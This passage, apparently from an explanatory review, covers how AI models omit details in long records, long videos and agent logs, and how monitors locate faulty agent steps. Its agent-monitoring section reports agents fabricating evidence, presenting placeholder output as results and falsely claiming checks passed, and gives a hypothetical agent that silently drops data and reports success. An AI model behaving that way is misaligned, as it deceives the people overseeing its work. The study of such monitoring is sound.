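On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, the best current models rarely contradict the record when answering hard questions about it, but their answers are incomplete more than a third of the time. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, with 98.9 percent of its responses free of contradictions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest completeness, at 64.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, with 43.9 percent of its responses passing. An incomplete answer is not necessarily an omission, because a wrong conclusion also fails the completeness test.

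The requirement about gaps matters for questions like the one about the generator. Some of the questions are about whether the record documents something, such as a patient's formal refusal of surgery, and the right answer is that it doesn't. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* calls for judges to treat such an absence as a finding.

Scores depend heavily on how lenient the judge is. While calibrating the test, Wisedocs found that a GPT-5.5 judge penalised small omissions, while a Claude judge tended to reward answers that got the overall story right. In August 2026, the best completeness score was 86.1 percent and the best pass rate was 64.4 percent, but those results came from an earlier set of judges and a different rubric, so the lower figures since then don't mean that models have got worse.

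MLCR-AA also doesn't show that length causes the omissions, since it has no short versions of the same cases. When Wisedocs mixed irrelevant forms into the cases in the original test, the effect was small, though it was largest for small models without reasoning. In one of these experiments, models were least accurate on the shortest cases. The difficulty seems to come more from the content of the questions than from the number of pages.

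### Source length in hospital summaries

Few studies measure how omissions in real summaries vary with the length of the source, and the medical ones use short sources. Legal summaries seem to have been studied even less. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write one-sentence histories of 99 emergency patients, whose notes averaged about 5,600 words. Physicians who didn't know who had written each sentence rated completeness at 3.69 out of 5 for the model's sentences and 3.25 for those written by other physicians. Completeness had no overall link with the length of the notes, and only a weak negative one with the length of the progress notes. A single sentence has to leave out nearly everything, so the study is weak evidence about longer summaries.

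Models drop details from very short documents too. In *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*, the summary of a 128-word hospital note kept 31 of its 37 items of information, and the summary of a 448-word note kept a similar share, 28 of 33. When the important passages in the shorter note were highlighted, the summary missed nothing.

Models sometimes leave out important information. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluated a tool in a Dutch hospital and found that 20 of the AI summaries, or 6.8 percent, scored two or less out of five for completeness. Half of those left out the clinical course, the account of what happened to the patient during the stay.

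### The odds of a complete answer

Longer inputs can produce more incomplete answers even if models don't get worse at reading them. Let q be the probability that a model reports any one relevant detail, and n the number of relevant details. If the model catches or misses each detail independently, the chance that none is missing is

P(complete) = qⁿ.

If a model reports each of 20 details independently with probability 0.95, it will report all 20 about 36 percent of the time. With a probability of 0.90, that falls to 12 percent. If the pump log doubles in length and the history of pump 4 grows to 40 entries, a model that still reports each entry with probability 0.95 will give a complete history only 13 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of reporting all 20 details, a model would have to report each one with a probability of about 0.997.

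The same calculation makes the MLCR-AA scores less surprising. If a complete answer needed eight separate points, a model that included each point about 95 percent of the time would score about 65 percent for completeness.

The formula makes the strong assumption that misses are independent. A model that skips one stretch of the log will miss neighbouring entries together, and one that overlooks a trip of pump 7 because of odd wording will probably overlook others with the same wording. When misses cluster like this, complete answers are more common than the formula predicts, but incomplete answers leave out more trips. With q = 0.95, the model misses one detail in 20 on average, whether or not its misses cluster. If they are independent, it has a 31 percent chance of reporting all 23 trips.

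## Long videos: missed moments and misplaced events

A model that reads the pump log receives every entry, even if it then overlooks some of them. Most video systems give the model only still images, or frames, taken from the video at regular intervals. The model can therefore miss an event in a long video because no frame shows it.

### What a sample of frames leaves out

In *HIMMEL*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that 32 video frames took up about 44,700 tokens in their baseline system, or about 1,400 per frame. At that rate, an hour of video at one frame per second would need about five million tokens, several times the context window of most current models. Lowering the resolution makes room for more frames but loses fine detail, so many developers sample a fixed number of frames at even intervals.

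Eltahir, Habibullah and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAtlas*, give the example of 64 frames from an hour of video, which leaves about 56 seconds between one frame and the next. Suppose that a camera films the pump hall for that hour, and that at some point a worker takes five seconds to close a valve. If the video lasts T seconds, the event lasts d seconds and the system takes N evenly spaced frames, the chance that at least one frame shows the event is

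P = min(1, d · N / T).

Here P is 5 × 64 / 3,600, or about 9 percent. In a ten-hour recording it is 0.9 percent. To be certain of catching the event in the one-hour video, the system would need 720 frames, and even then it might get only one frame of the event. A single image of a hand on a valve doesn't show whether the worker is opening it or closing it.

Sixty-four frames use the same number of tokens whether they come from a minute of video or a day, so when the number of frames is fixed, a longer video doesn't give the model a longer input. A fall in accuracy with duration is therefore closer to the effect of removing most of the pages from the pump log before the model reads it. It differs from the decay measured on text, where the model gets more tokens as the input grows.

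Jin and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with data, already stored in compressed video, about which parts of the image move between frames. With eight frames plus this motion data, their model scored 63.5 percent on the Video-MME benchmark, compared with 61.2 percent for 32 frames alone, and used less than a third of the tokens. Part of the gain came from extra training, since a 32-frame model with the same training scored 62.0 percent. The method itself therefore added about 1.5 points.

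### Brief events

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models in *Moment-Video* on 1,000 questions about brief events, such as which way an object moved after an impact or how many times something happened. They timed the relevant events by hand in 300 of the videos, and 88 percent of those events lasted a second or less. The best model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6 percent of the questions correctly, while people answered 84.3 percent of a sample correctly. Under the strict scoring, a model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it picked the right option in every one of several orderings of the options.

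Accuracy was much lower on longer videos. Seed-2.0-Pro scored above 41 percent on videos under 20 seconds, 33.7 percent on those of 20 to 60 seconds, and 4.8 percent on those of three minutes or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 4.8 percent on the longest videos, and Qwen3.5-27B got none of them right. Liu and colleagues warn that the two longest groups contain few videos. The longest may contain only 21, since one right answer out of 21 would give a score of 4.76 percent. Even with 21 videos, a model that was still right 40 percent of the time would score that low only about once in 3,000 tries, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. However, the longer videos may also have harder questions.

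Missing frames probably explain some of it. Models that took video as frames got at most 128 in this test, so in a three-minute video the frames were 1.4 seconds apart, longer than most of the events lasted.

But missing frames can't explain all the errors. Human reviewers looked at the frames that several open models had received for 300 questions, and judged that the frames contained enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model. The models answered only 21 to 32 percent of those correctly.

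Qwen3.6-27B answered some questions correctly even without footage of the event. When the researchers removed every frame that showed it, the model's accuracy fell from 30.7 to 15.7 percent. The model presumably guessed, or inferred the answer from the rest of the scene. A user would have no way to tell such an answer from one based on the event.

### Films and television episodes

In *Video-HolmesV2*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used much longer videos, from ten-minute short films to two-hour feature films. They designed the questions to require both picture and sound. The models they tested are now old. The table shows percentage accuracy on reasoning questions, as a simple average over the genres in each group.

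| Model | 10–20 min | 20–30 min | 30–60 min | Over 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.3 | 59.1 | 63.8 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51.1 | 41.7 | 56.6 | 46.8 |

All five models in the table did worse on feature films than on the shortest videos, by between 4 and 26 points. Three of them did better at 30 to 60 minutes than at 20 to 30, and InternVL3-8B did best of all there, although Wei and colleagues describe the decline as almost steady.

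The groups differ in more than length. The 30-to-60-minute group consists of television series, and the longest group consists of films. The questions were also generated differently. For series, the researchers gave the question-writing models background about the story, and for feature films they had the models work backwards from viewers' comments. The mix of genres changes too. In the genre labelled "plot", Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.6 percent on the shortest videos, 81.3 percent on series and 66.2 percent on feature films. Its lower score on films could come from their length, from the way the questions were written, or from films being harder to follow.

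Wei and colleagues blame attention dilution, but they report no measurements of attention to test this. They also mention a simpler explanation for GPT-4o, which is that it received at most 50 frames. For a video of average length, that is one frame every 52 seconds.

The models also had to say what evidence supported each answer and when it occurred. On reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right option 73.1 percent of the time but scored only 35.2 out of 100 for its evidence. Qwen3-VL-235B chose correctly 55.1 percent of the time and scored 8.5 for its evidence. Evidence from the wrong part of the video scores zero, so a low score can mean that the model invented an event or gave a real event the wrong time.

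At least some of the evidence was invented. Asked about a crime drama, Qwen3-VL-235B picked the right option but supported it with a scene at a body dumping site and the sound of police sirens, neither of which is in the video. Wei and colleagues think the model had learned the plot in training. A manager's recording of a pump hall has no published plot, so a model couldn't answer correctly this way, but it could still describe what usually happens in pump halls.

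### Naming the moment

Suppose the manager asks when the worker closed the valve. Identifying the start and end times of that event is called temporal localisation. Researchers usually score an answer by dividing its overlap with the true interval by the total time the two cover. A perfect answer scores 1, and one that misses the event entirely scores 0.

In *OmniCompass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 820 videos lasting from 30 seconds to 88 minutes. For each video, they asked the model to say when something happens (temporal localisation), say where it appears in the picture, and answer a multiple-choice question about the content. They asked every question twice, once in words alone and once with a reference picture, and gave credit only for what the model got right both times. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 69.1 percent on the multiple-choice questions and 27.1 on temporal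 localisation. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.4 and 26.3.

Liu and colleagues also split ten models' scores by video duration. All ten were worse at temporal localisation on videos of five minutes or more than on videos under 90 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 33.8 to 21.0, and Seed-2.1-Pro's from 33.4 to 15.1. On the longer videos, only six of the ten did worse on the multiple-choice questions, and only five did worse at finding things in the picture. Liu and colleagues caution that the longer videos also differ in content and targets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of duration.

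The design makes some decline in temporal localisation almost inevitable, because the larger models received about 64 frames from every video, however long it was. The frames are about a second apart in a one-minute video and more than nine seconds apart in a ten-minute one. If an event begins between two frames, they don't show exactly when it began.

The same timing error also lowers the score more for short events. An answer that is two seconds late gets 0.33 for a four-second event and 0.90 for a 40-second one. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 7.9 on the quarter of events that took up the smallest share of their video and 43.1 on the quarter that took up the largest. Events in the longer videos probably take up a smaller share, which alone would lower the scores.

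Two further experiments in the same study suggest that some of the problem is easy to fix. Giving Gemini 128 frames instead of 8 raised its temporal localisation score by 22 points and its multiple-choice score by 20. Stating each frame's time in the input raised its temporal localisation score by 18 points. Without those times, a model has to infer when a frame occurred from its place in the sequence.

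### Giving the system the right moment

Low scores for naming a moment matter most if they lead to wrong answers. Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, tested whether they do by controlling which part of a video a system watched. They used 2,522 questions about 227 videos from a benchmark that records where the evidence for each answer is. The median video lasts 26 minutes and the median piece of evidence ten seconds. A set of 32 frames spread over 26 minutes has only about a one-in-five chance of including a ten-second event.

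Three open systems answered each question several times, with everything the same except the window of video they watched (accuracy in percent):

| What the system watched | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct window | 46.6 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| The window that the system chose itself | 34.1 | 35.9 | – |
| The whole video | 27.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| A random window of the same length | 29.0 | 31.4 | 30.6 |

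Replacing the random window with the correct one raised accuracy by 16.6 to 17.9 points. This is strong evidence that failing to find the moment causes many of the errors, because the question, the model and the length of the window were the same in both cases. EVA and VideoMind choose their own windows in normal use, and their choices recovered only about a quarter of the possible gain. (Video-R1 has no step for choosing a window.)

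The window didn't need to be precise. Making it up to eight times as long, or about 80 seconds for a typical piece of evidence, barely lowered accuracy. This may help explain why longer videos lowered temporal localisation scores for every model in OmniCompass but lowered question-answering scores for only some. A model that misplaces an event by ten seconds may still have used roughly the right part of the video.

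Gong and colleagues conclude that finding the right moment matters about four times as much as seeing it well, but that ratio depends on the conditions they chose. They compared a completely wrong window with a correct window in which half the frames were missing or came from elsewhere. Replacing all the frames in the correct window would have had much the same effect as choosing a wrong window.

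Even when they watched the correct window, all three systems got more than half of the questions wrong, so finding the moment is only part of the problem. A check of the evidence behind their correct answers found that 42 to 65 percent of those answers had no support in the video. None of the three is a frontier system, and stronger models may find the right moment more often.

Dropping three quarters of the frames from the correct window had little effect on accuracy, but replacing them with frames from elsewhere in the same video lowered it more clearly. If the manager asks about the valve on pump 4, a system that shows the model someone closing a different valve may do worse than one that shows it only a few frames of the right valve.

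### Real events, wrong person

A model can also process the right frames but connect them wrongly. In *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026) inserted short advertisements into longer videos and asked about combinations that never occurred. In one case, the main video shows the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the advertisement is for McDonald's. An answer that Tyson is eating McDonald's would be a misattribution. The researchers call this "bag-of-events" behaviour because the model seems to retain the events but not the connections between them.

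Some models say yes to almost anything, so the study needed control questions. One kind asked about something that is nowhere in the video, such as whether Tyson is eating ramen. Another asked about something that really happens, to catch models that say no too often. Here are the error rates for several of the models on the videos with inserted advertisements, in percent:

| Model | Accepts a mixed-up event | Accepts an absent event | Denies a real event |
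|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.8 | 40.9 | 3.1 |
| Molmo2 4B | 51.6 | 20.7 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 36.7 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.5 | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.5, as an agent | 5.1 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
| Average of the 11 video models | 26.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 |

The 11 video models, which don't include GPT-5.5, accepted mixed-up events about twice as often as absent ones on average. People made no errors on a sample of these questions. The models differed greatly, though. Gemma 4 31B rarely mixed events up. Qwen3-VL 8B did so just as rarely, but it also denied a fifth of the events that happened, so its low rate may partly reflect a tendency to answer no.

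The results were similar for YouTube videos in which the makers themselves had included a sponsor's message, with averages of 30.2 percent for mixed-up events and 12.4 percent for absent ones.

These rates may be somewhat higher than in ordinary use, because Chew and colleagues made sure that at least a quarter of the frames came from the advertisement for models that accept 32 frames or fewer. Evenly spaced frames might have missed the advertisement entirely, leaving such a model nothing to mix up. In Qwen3.5 9B, the model they examined most closely, adding frames improved understanding of the main video but did not reduce the rate of mixed-up events.

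This study did not vary video length, so it cannot show whether longer videos cause more misattribution. One result is some evidence against it. In videos made by joining five clips, models mixed up events from two clips more often when the clips were close together than when they were far apart. But a day of footage contains many more events to confuse.

The pump hall would also be harder than an advertisement in a documentary, because all the workers wear the same overalls and do similar jobs. An earlier benchmark, ELV-Halluc, covers this kind of case. Chew and colleagues describe it as a test of whether models confuse parts of a long video that share a topic. When Gong and colleagues ran it, its measures of this confusion came out slightly below zero for two of their systems, and they could not tell whether the systems or the measures had failed.

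### Sound, subtitles and search

Sound and subtitles cover every second of a video, so they can reveal an event that falls between two frames. In the part of OmniCompass that includes sound, adding the soundtrack raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's temporal localisation score by 29 points and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's by 11, but slightly lowered MiMo-V2.5's. The researchers wrote these questions to depend on the sound, so the gain would be smaller for something silent, such as a warning light.

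A system can also look at the video more than once. Eltahir and colleagues' system, Video-RLM, searches much as a film editor uses a contact sheet:

1. It divides the video into 64 equal parts and shows the model one frame from each, in an eight-by-eight grid.
2. The model picks the parts that look promising.
3. The system divides each of those into 64 again and shows a new grid.
4. The model saves useful frames with their times, and blacks out the parts where it found nothing.
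5. It answers when it judges that it has enough evidence, or when its budget runs out.

In a ten-hour video, each square of the first grid covers more than nine minutes, each square of the second about nine seconds, and each square of the third about a seventh of a second. The number of levels therefore grows very slowly with the length of the video.

To test this, the researchers made ten-hour videos by joining shorter ones from two benchmarks, each question being about just one of them. LongVideoBench came with subtitles and Video-MME without. They compared the search with two other methods, one that uses 160 evenly spaced frames and one that reads written captions of the whole video. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original videos and on the ten-hour versions:

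| Method | LongVideoBench, original | LongVideoBench, 10 hours | Video-MME, original | Video-MME, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, evenly spaced frames | 61.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3.5, captions | 62.4 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5, search | 52.5 | 47.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, search | 72.0 | 70.1 | 76.2 | 69.1 |

Qwen lost 12 to 13 points with evenly spaced frames. The frames were almost four minutes apart in the ten-hour videos, so many of the answers it still got right must have come from long scenes, subtitles or guesses.

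The caption method lost 0.3 points on the benchmark with subtitles and 28 points on the one without. This suggests that subtitles can make up for nearly all the effect of length, although the two benchmarks also have different videos and questions. Part of the larger loss occurred because the captions often didn't fit into Qwen's context window and the system had to cut them off.

Scores fell least overall when the models searched the video. Gemini 3 Flash lost 1.9 points with subtitles and 7.1 without. Qwen lost 0.7 points on Video-MME, but it scored much lower with search than with evenly spaced frames to begin with, and search was still slightly behind at ten hours. The researchers did not test Gemini with evenly spaced frames at ten hours, so it is unknown how much of its stability comes from the search.

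The joined videos are also easier to search than a real recording. A cooking video stands out on a grid among football matches and lectures, while ten hours of the pump hall would give 64 nearly identical pictures. Eltahir and colleagues acknowledge that the search takes longer when the first grid contains no clue.

One of their examples resembles the question about how often pump 7 tripped. Asked how many yellow cards a 25-minute football video showed, the system ran eight rounds of search, looked at 4.7 percent of the frames, used 449,000 tokens and correctly answered eight. A single success doesn't show how often such counts are right, and the system can miss events in two obvious ways. It sometimes stops searching too early, which the researchers list among its main errors. It also blacks out the parts where it found nothing, so an event it overlooks there may stay hidden for the rest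 of the search.

Choosing frames by their relevance to the question has not always helped either. On Moment-Video, two such methods gave three models no consistent gain over evenly spaced frames. Both missed some events that evenly spaced frames had caught. With one of them, 567 of the 609 events had at least one frame, compared with 582 for evenly spaced frames.

### Recordings of 24 to 106 hours

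For recordings that last days, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models*, turned the video into text first. Their system, DeLoVi-S, writes a caption for every clip of 10 to 30 seconds and adds a transcript of the speech. When a question comes in, a fast model scores each caption for relevance, and a language model answers from the best 100. They compared it with an earlier search system, MERIT, with GPT-6 Luna writing the answers in both (accuracy in percent):

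| Length of the recording | DeLoVi-S | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| 23.6 hours | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 51.9 hours | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| 105.6 hours | 39.3 | 27.5 |

Accuracy is low at all three lengths, but it doesn't fall steadily with length, and both systems did worst on the shortest recording. The three lengths add up to 181.1 hours, the dataset's total, so each row apparently comes from a single recording. With only three recordings, differences in their content could easily outweigh any effect of length. Comparing the two systems is more informative because both searched the same footage. The comparison suggests that the search method matters a great deal at 106 hours.

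DeLoVi-S did much better on EgoLifeQA, a set of questions about week-long videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. It answered 77.6 percent correctly with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and 72.6 percent with GPT-6 Luna. For a quarter of the questions, however, none of its 100 clips contained the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the scoring model with a simple keyword search, the clips contained the evidence for only 54.0 percent of questions, yet GPT-6 Luna still answered 65.2 percent correctly, so it must have answered at least 11 percent correctly without the evidence clips. Some of those answers may have come from other useful clips, and others were probably lucky guesses.

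Scoring every caption takes more than a million tokens per question for a week of video. A second version, DeLoVi-E, searches summaries of hours and days first and uses about 36,000 tokens, but scores three points lower on EgoLifeQA. Neither version can recover a detail that the captions left out. If a clip's caption describes a worker inspecting the pumps but omits that he closed a valve, searching the captions won't reveal that he closed it.

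Questions that need evidence from several moments are still much harder than those that need it from one. EgoMemReason also uses week-long videos, but its questions draw on five separate segments on average. DeLoVi-S with GPT-6.1 Sol answered 44.4 percent of them correctly.

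## Reviewing the logs of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Its trajectory is the step-by-step record of its messages, tool calls and results. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of runs by coding agents, and the two most elaborate agent frameworks averaged more than 40 steps and about 90,000 tokens per task. Few people will read that much after every task, so some developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read the trajectory and report what a person should check.

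Unlike a maintenance log, much of a trajectory is the agent's own account of its work, which may be false. Li and colleagues found that agents often made up evidence or presented placeholder output as real results on tasks that no model in their collection could solve. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported it had successfully checked a connection to an outside service. The check had only reused a stored response, so nobody knew whether the connection worked.

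Suppose the manager of the pumping station has an agent turn the 300-page log into a database. The agent takes 120 steps, including these:

- At step 12 it misreads a date, and at step 15 it corrects the mistake.
- At step 31 its program fails on entries that nobody signed, so it drops them.
- At step 110 it counts 19 trips of pump 7. The log has 23, but four are in unsigned entries.
- At step 120 it reports that the database is complete and all checks passed.

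If the manager later finds that trips are missing, a monitor can look for the step that caused this, step 31. A monitor can also read the log before anyone notices a problem and flag the decision to drop entries for the manager to confirm. In both cases, it should cite the part of the log that supports its finding.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Benchmarks for finding errors in agent logs appeared in 2025. TRAIL provided a list of error types and a set of agent logs that people had annotated. Who&When tests whether a model can identify which agent in a team was responsible for a failure, and at which step. The step to find is usually the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

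Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, gave seven models failed trajectories and asked them to identify the decisive step. They also tested their own system, TrajDebug, which runs on an older open model, Qwen3-235B. An answer counted only if it named the exact step. The table shows some of the results in percent, with the datasets in order of length. The random-guess column is one divided by the mean number of steps.

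| Kind of task (dataset) | Mean steps | Random guess | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions, generated agent teams (Who&When) | 9 | 11 | 46.8 | 28.6 | 48.4 |
| Research questions (GAIA) | 29 | 3 | 30.6 | 20.4 | 38.8 |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 29 | 3 | 52.5 | 41.5 | 52.8 |
| Research questions, hand-built agent teams (Who&When) | 52 | 2 | 20.7 | 13.8 | 22.4 |
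| Online shopping (WebShop) | 52 | 2 | 32.0 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 60 | 2 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 26.0 |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | 120 | 1 | 17.4 | 10.5 | 24.4 |

Qi and colleagues grouped the trajectories by length. The methods they compared were 35 to 50 percent accurate on the shortest trajectories but less than 15 percent accurate on the longest, while TrajDebug's accuracy stayed above 20 percent.

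The kind of task matters too. GAIA and τ²-Bench trajectories are about equally long, but Gemini's scores on them differ by 22 points. SWE-Bench Pro trajectories are twice as long as those from ALFWorld, yet Gemini did almost as well on them.

Part of the decline may also come from the test rather than from how well the models read. A longer trajectory offers more wrong answers to choose from, and Gemini did about four times as well as random guessing on the nine-step trajectories but about 20 times as well on the 120-step ones. The models that read the trajectory directly also received only part of it if it was too long, so some may never have received the evidence. A manager who needs to know which step to look at would still get a wrong answer more often on longer trajectories.

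*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline with a different system. DeFA divides the trajectory into segments, traces how later steps use the results of earlier ones, then chooses the decisive error. Using GLM-5.2, it identified the exact step in 45.8 percent of Who&When trajectories of 11 to 32 steps, and in 17.2 percent of those of 33 to 130 steps. The best rival method scored 33.3 percent on the shorter trajectories and also scored lower than DeFA on the longer ones.

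Who&When contains 126 trajectories from generated agent teams, which average fewer than nine steps, and 58 from hand-built teams, which average about 50. Comparing short and long trajectories across the whole dataset therefore also compares different agents. Both of DeFA's groups above probably come mainly from the hand-built teams, so comparing them is fairer, though the longer trajectories may still contain harder tasks.

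A monitor that misses the exact step can still direct a person to roughly the right place. Over all of Who&When, DeFA named the exact step 52.7 percent of the time and came within three steps 71.7 percent of the time. When GLM-5.2 was simply given the whole trajectory and asked for the step, it named the exact step only 17.9 percent of the time but came within three steps 68.5 percent of the time. However, most of these trajectories are so short that coming within three steps is easy. In a nine-step trajectory, an answer of step 5 is within three steps of seven of the nine possible steps.

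### Errors that the agent repaired

Longer failed trajectories also contain more errors that did not cause the failure. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed trajectories, which had 1,373 steps in total. The annotators found 381 errors, between seven and eight per trajectory, but only one in each trajectory was decisive. The average number of errors rose with trajectory length.

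The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, like the misread date at step 12. Another 22 stayed in place but did no damage because no later step depended on them. The remaining 104 persisted until the end, so not all the extra errors were harmless. Many of these 104 may have resulted from an earlier mistake, as the count of 19 trips resulted from dropping the unsigned entries.

These errors are difficult distractors because each one is a real error. A monitor that reports step 12 has read that step correctly but missed the correction three steps later. One that reports step 110 has found a wrong number but not where it came from. To choose step 31, the monitor has to trace the consequences of each error through the rest of the log.

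TrajDebug records whether the agent repaired each error and whether the error affected the final result. When Qi and colleagues removed this stage, the system's average accuracy on customer service and programming tasks fell from 38.6 to 31.3 percent.

Monitors may also blame whichever agent was working when a problem became visible. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found that when several methods blamed the wrong agent, they most often chose one that verifies results or retrieves information late in a task. They suggest that earlier mistakes first become visible there. But these agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so a monitor that guessed from which agents usually fail would blame them too.

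### Studies that found no steady decline

Xia and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly and found no steady relation between length and accuracy on the generated teams. Their method fine-tunes a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Its accuracy by length of trajectory, in percent, was as follows:

| Generated teams | Under 2,000 tokens | 2,000–2,500 | 2,500–2,900 | Over 2,900 |
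|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 54.6 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Exact step | 36.4 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 45.5 |

| Hand-built teams | Under 3,000 tokens | 3,000–5,200 | 5,200–12,000 | Over 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 66.7 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Exact step | 50.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first table is weak evidence that length does no harm, because the boundaries between its four groups span only 900 tokens and each group has only 10 or 11 cases. In the second table, which covers a much wider range, the method found the exact step in three of the six shortest cases and in none of the 12 longest. It still named the right agent in half of those 12, but naming the agent is easier because the hand-built teams have only five different agents in total.

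Other results on how length affects monitoring are mixed. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found that as sessions grew longer, two of seven monitors lost up to 39 points of accuracy while the other five held steady or improved. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found that longer agent runs were generally easier to monitor.

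A longer run could make problems either harder or easier for a monitor to detect. It contains more material to confuse the monitor, but an agent that pursues the wrong goal for 100 steps also leaves more signs of it than one that does so for five. The dropped entries in the manager's example appear as a single line in a long record, so they would probably get harder to find as the run grew.

### Decisions a person should check

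In all the fault-finding tests above, the monitor is told that the task failed. The manager usually doesn't know whether it failed. Before relying on the database, the manager wants to hear about decisions such as dropping the unsigned entries. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose, AgentMonBench, with three parts of 100 cases each.

In SpecGAP, the monitor receives a software project and a document that describes what the software should do. The researchers deleted about five requirements per document, 484 in total. The monitor must find choices in the code that the document does not specify and write a question for the user. For example, if the rule for scoring unanswered test questions is missing from the document, the way the code scores them could change which model ranks first.

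SilentSwap changes the code and leaves the document intact. Each project has five changes that contradict the document but pass the project's existing tests. For instance, the changed code might accept answers that are close in meaning where the document requires an exact match. The monitor is told that there are five changes and must locate and explain them.

FeedbackTrace is the only part that uses trajectories. It comes from real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to just before the objection and names the one decision the user would most want to confirm. It must also cite one or two pieces of evidence, each a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. In one case, an agent's cleanup routine risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

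Sun and colleagues ran eight models as monitors, once on the original material and once on a version that a program had organised into a graph of the evidence. The table gives one score out of 100 from each part, without and with the graph. The SpecGAP score measures how well the monitor identified the missing requirements, and the SilentSwap score measures how precisely it located the changed code. The FeedbackTrace score is the percentage of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

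| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 → 32.6 | 40.3 → 45.5 | 53 → 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.5 → 39.2 | 41.7 → 62.3 | 54 → 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 → 50.5 | 46.4 → 67.1 | 55 → 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.8 → 33.1 | 29.4 → 42.5 | 48 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.6 → 37.2 | 26.2 → 49.2 | 54 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.3 → 21.8 | 28.8 → 40.8 | 34 → 37 |
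| Kimi K3 | 49.4 → 55.8 | 55.5 → 68.1 | 55 → 61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.1 → 52.6 | 56.0 → 70.8 | 51 → 57 |

Even with the graph, no monitor cited correct evidence in more than 61 percent of the real sessions. These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Sun and colleagues ran six of the monitors with reasoning turned off and the other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, with low reasoning. Turning reasoning on made a large difference for some models in Lewis's document tests, and it may here too. The settings also make it hard to tell whether Kimi and GLM are better monitors or just benefited from reasoning.

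### Scores on longer sessions

Sun and colleagues divided the cases in each part into thirds by length and averaged the scores of three monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In FeedbackTrace, the median session had about 9,500 tokens in the shortest third, 29,000 in the middle third and 86,000 in the longest third. The longest session had about 327,000. Without the graph, the share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 66.7 percent in the shortest third to 42.2 percent in the longest. In SilentSwap, the score for locating changes fell from 55.7 to 42.9, and the decline in SpecGAP was smaller.

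The thirds hold different sessions, so this comparison doesn't isolate length. A longer session may involve a more complicated project, or an objection to a subtler decision. It also has more pieces of evidence, so a random citation is less likely to be correct. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because each third has only 33 or 34 sessions. Isolating length would take a padding experiment on agent sessions.

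Still, a manager who gives the monitor longer sessions will face all of these difficulties at once. These monitors could support their reports with the right evidence in roughly two out of three short sessions but fewer than half of long ones.

A monitor can fail to cite evidence that was in its input. Sun and colleagues examined the FeedbackTrace cases in which the same three monitors, using the graph, failed to identify the decision properly. In every case, the monitor had received the relevant events. They classify these as failures of judgement, but that classification would also cover a monitor that overlooked the evidence among tens of thousands of other tokens, which is the failure that the needle tests and position experiments measure.

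### Organising the evidence

The graph that Sun and colleagues tested takes no extra model calls to build. For a trajectory, an ordinary program does the following:

1. It splits the record into pieces of evidence and keeps a reference to where each piece came from.
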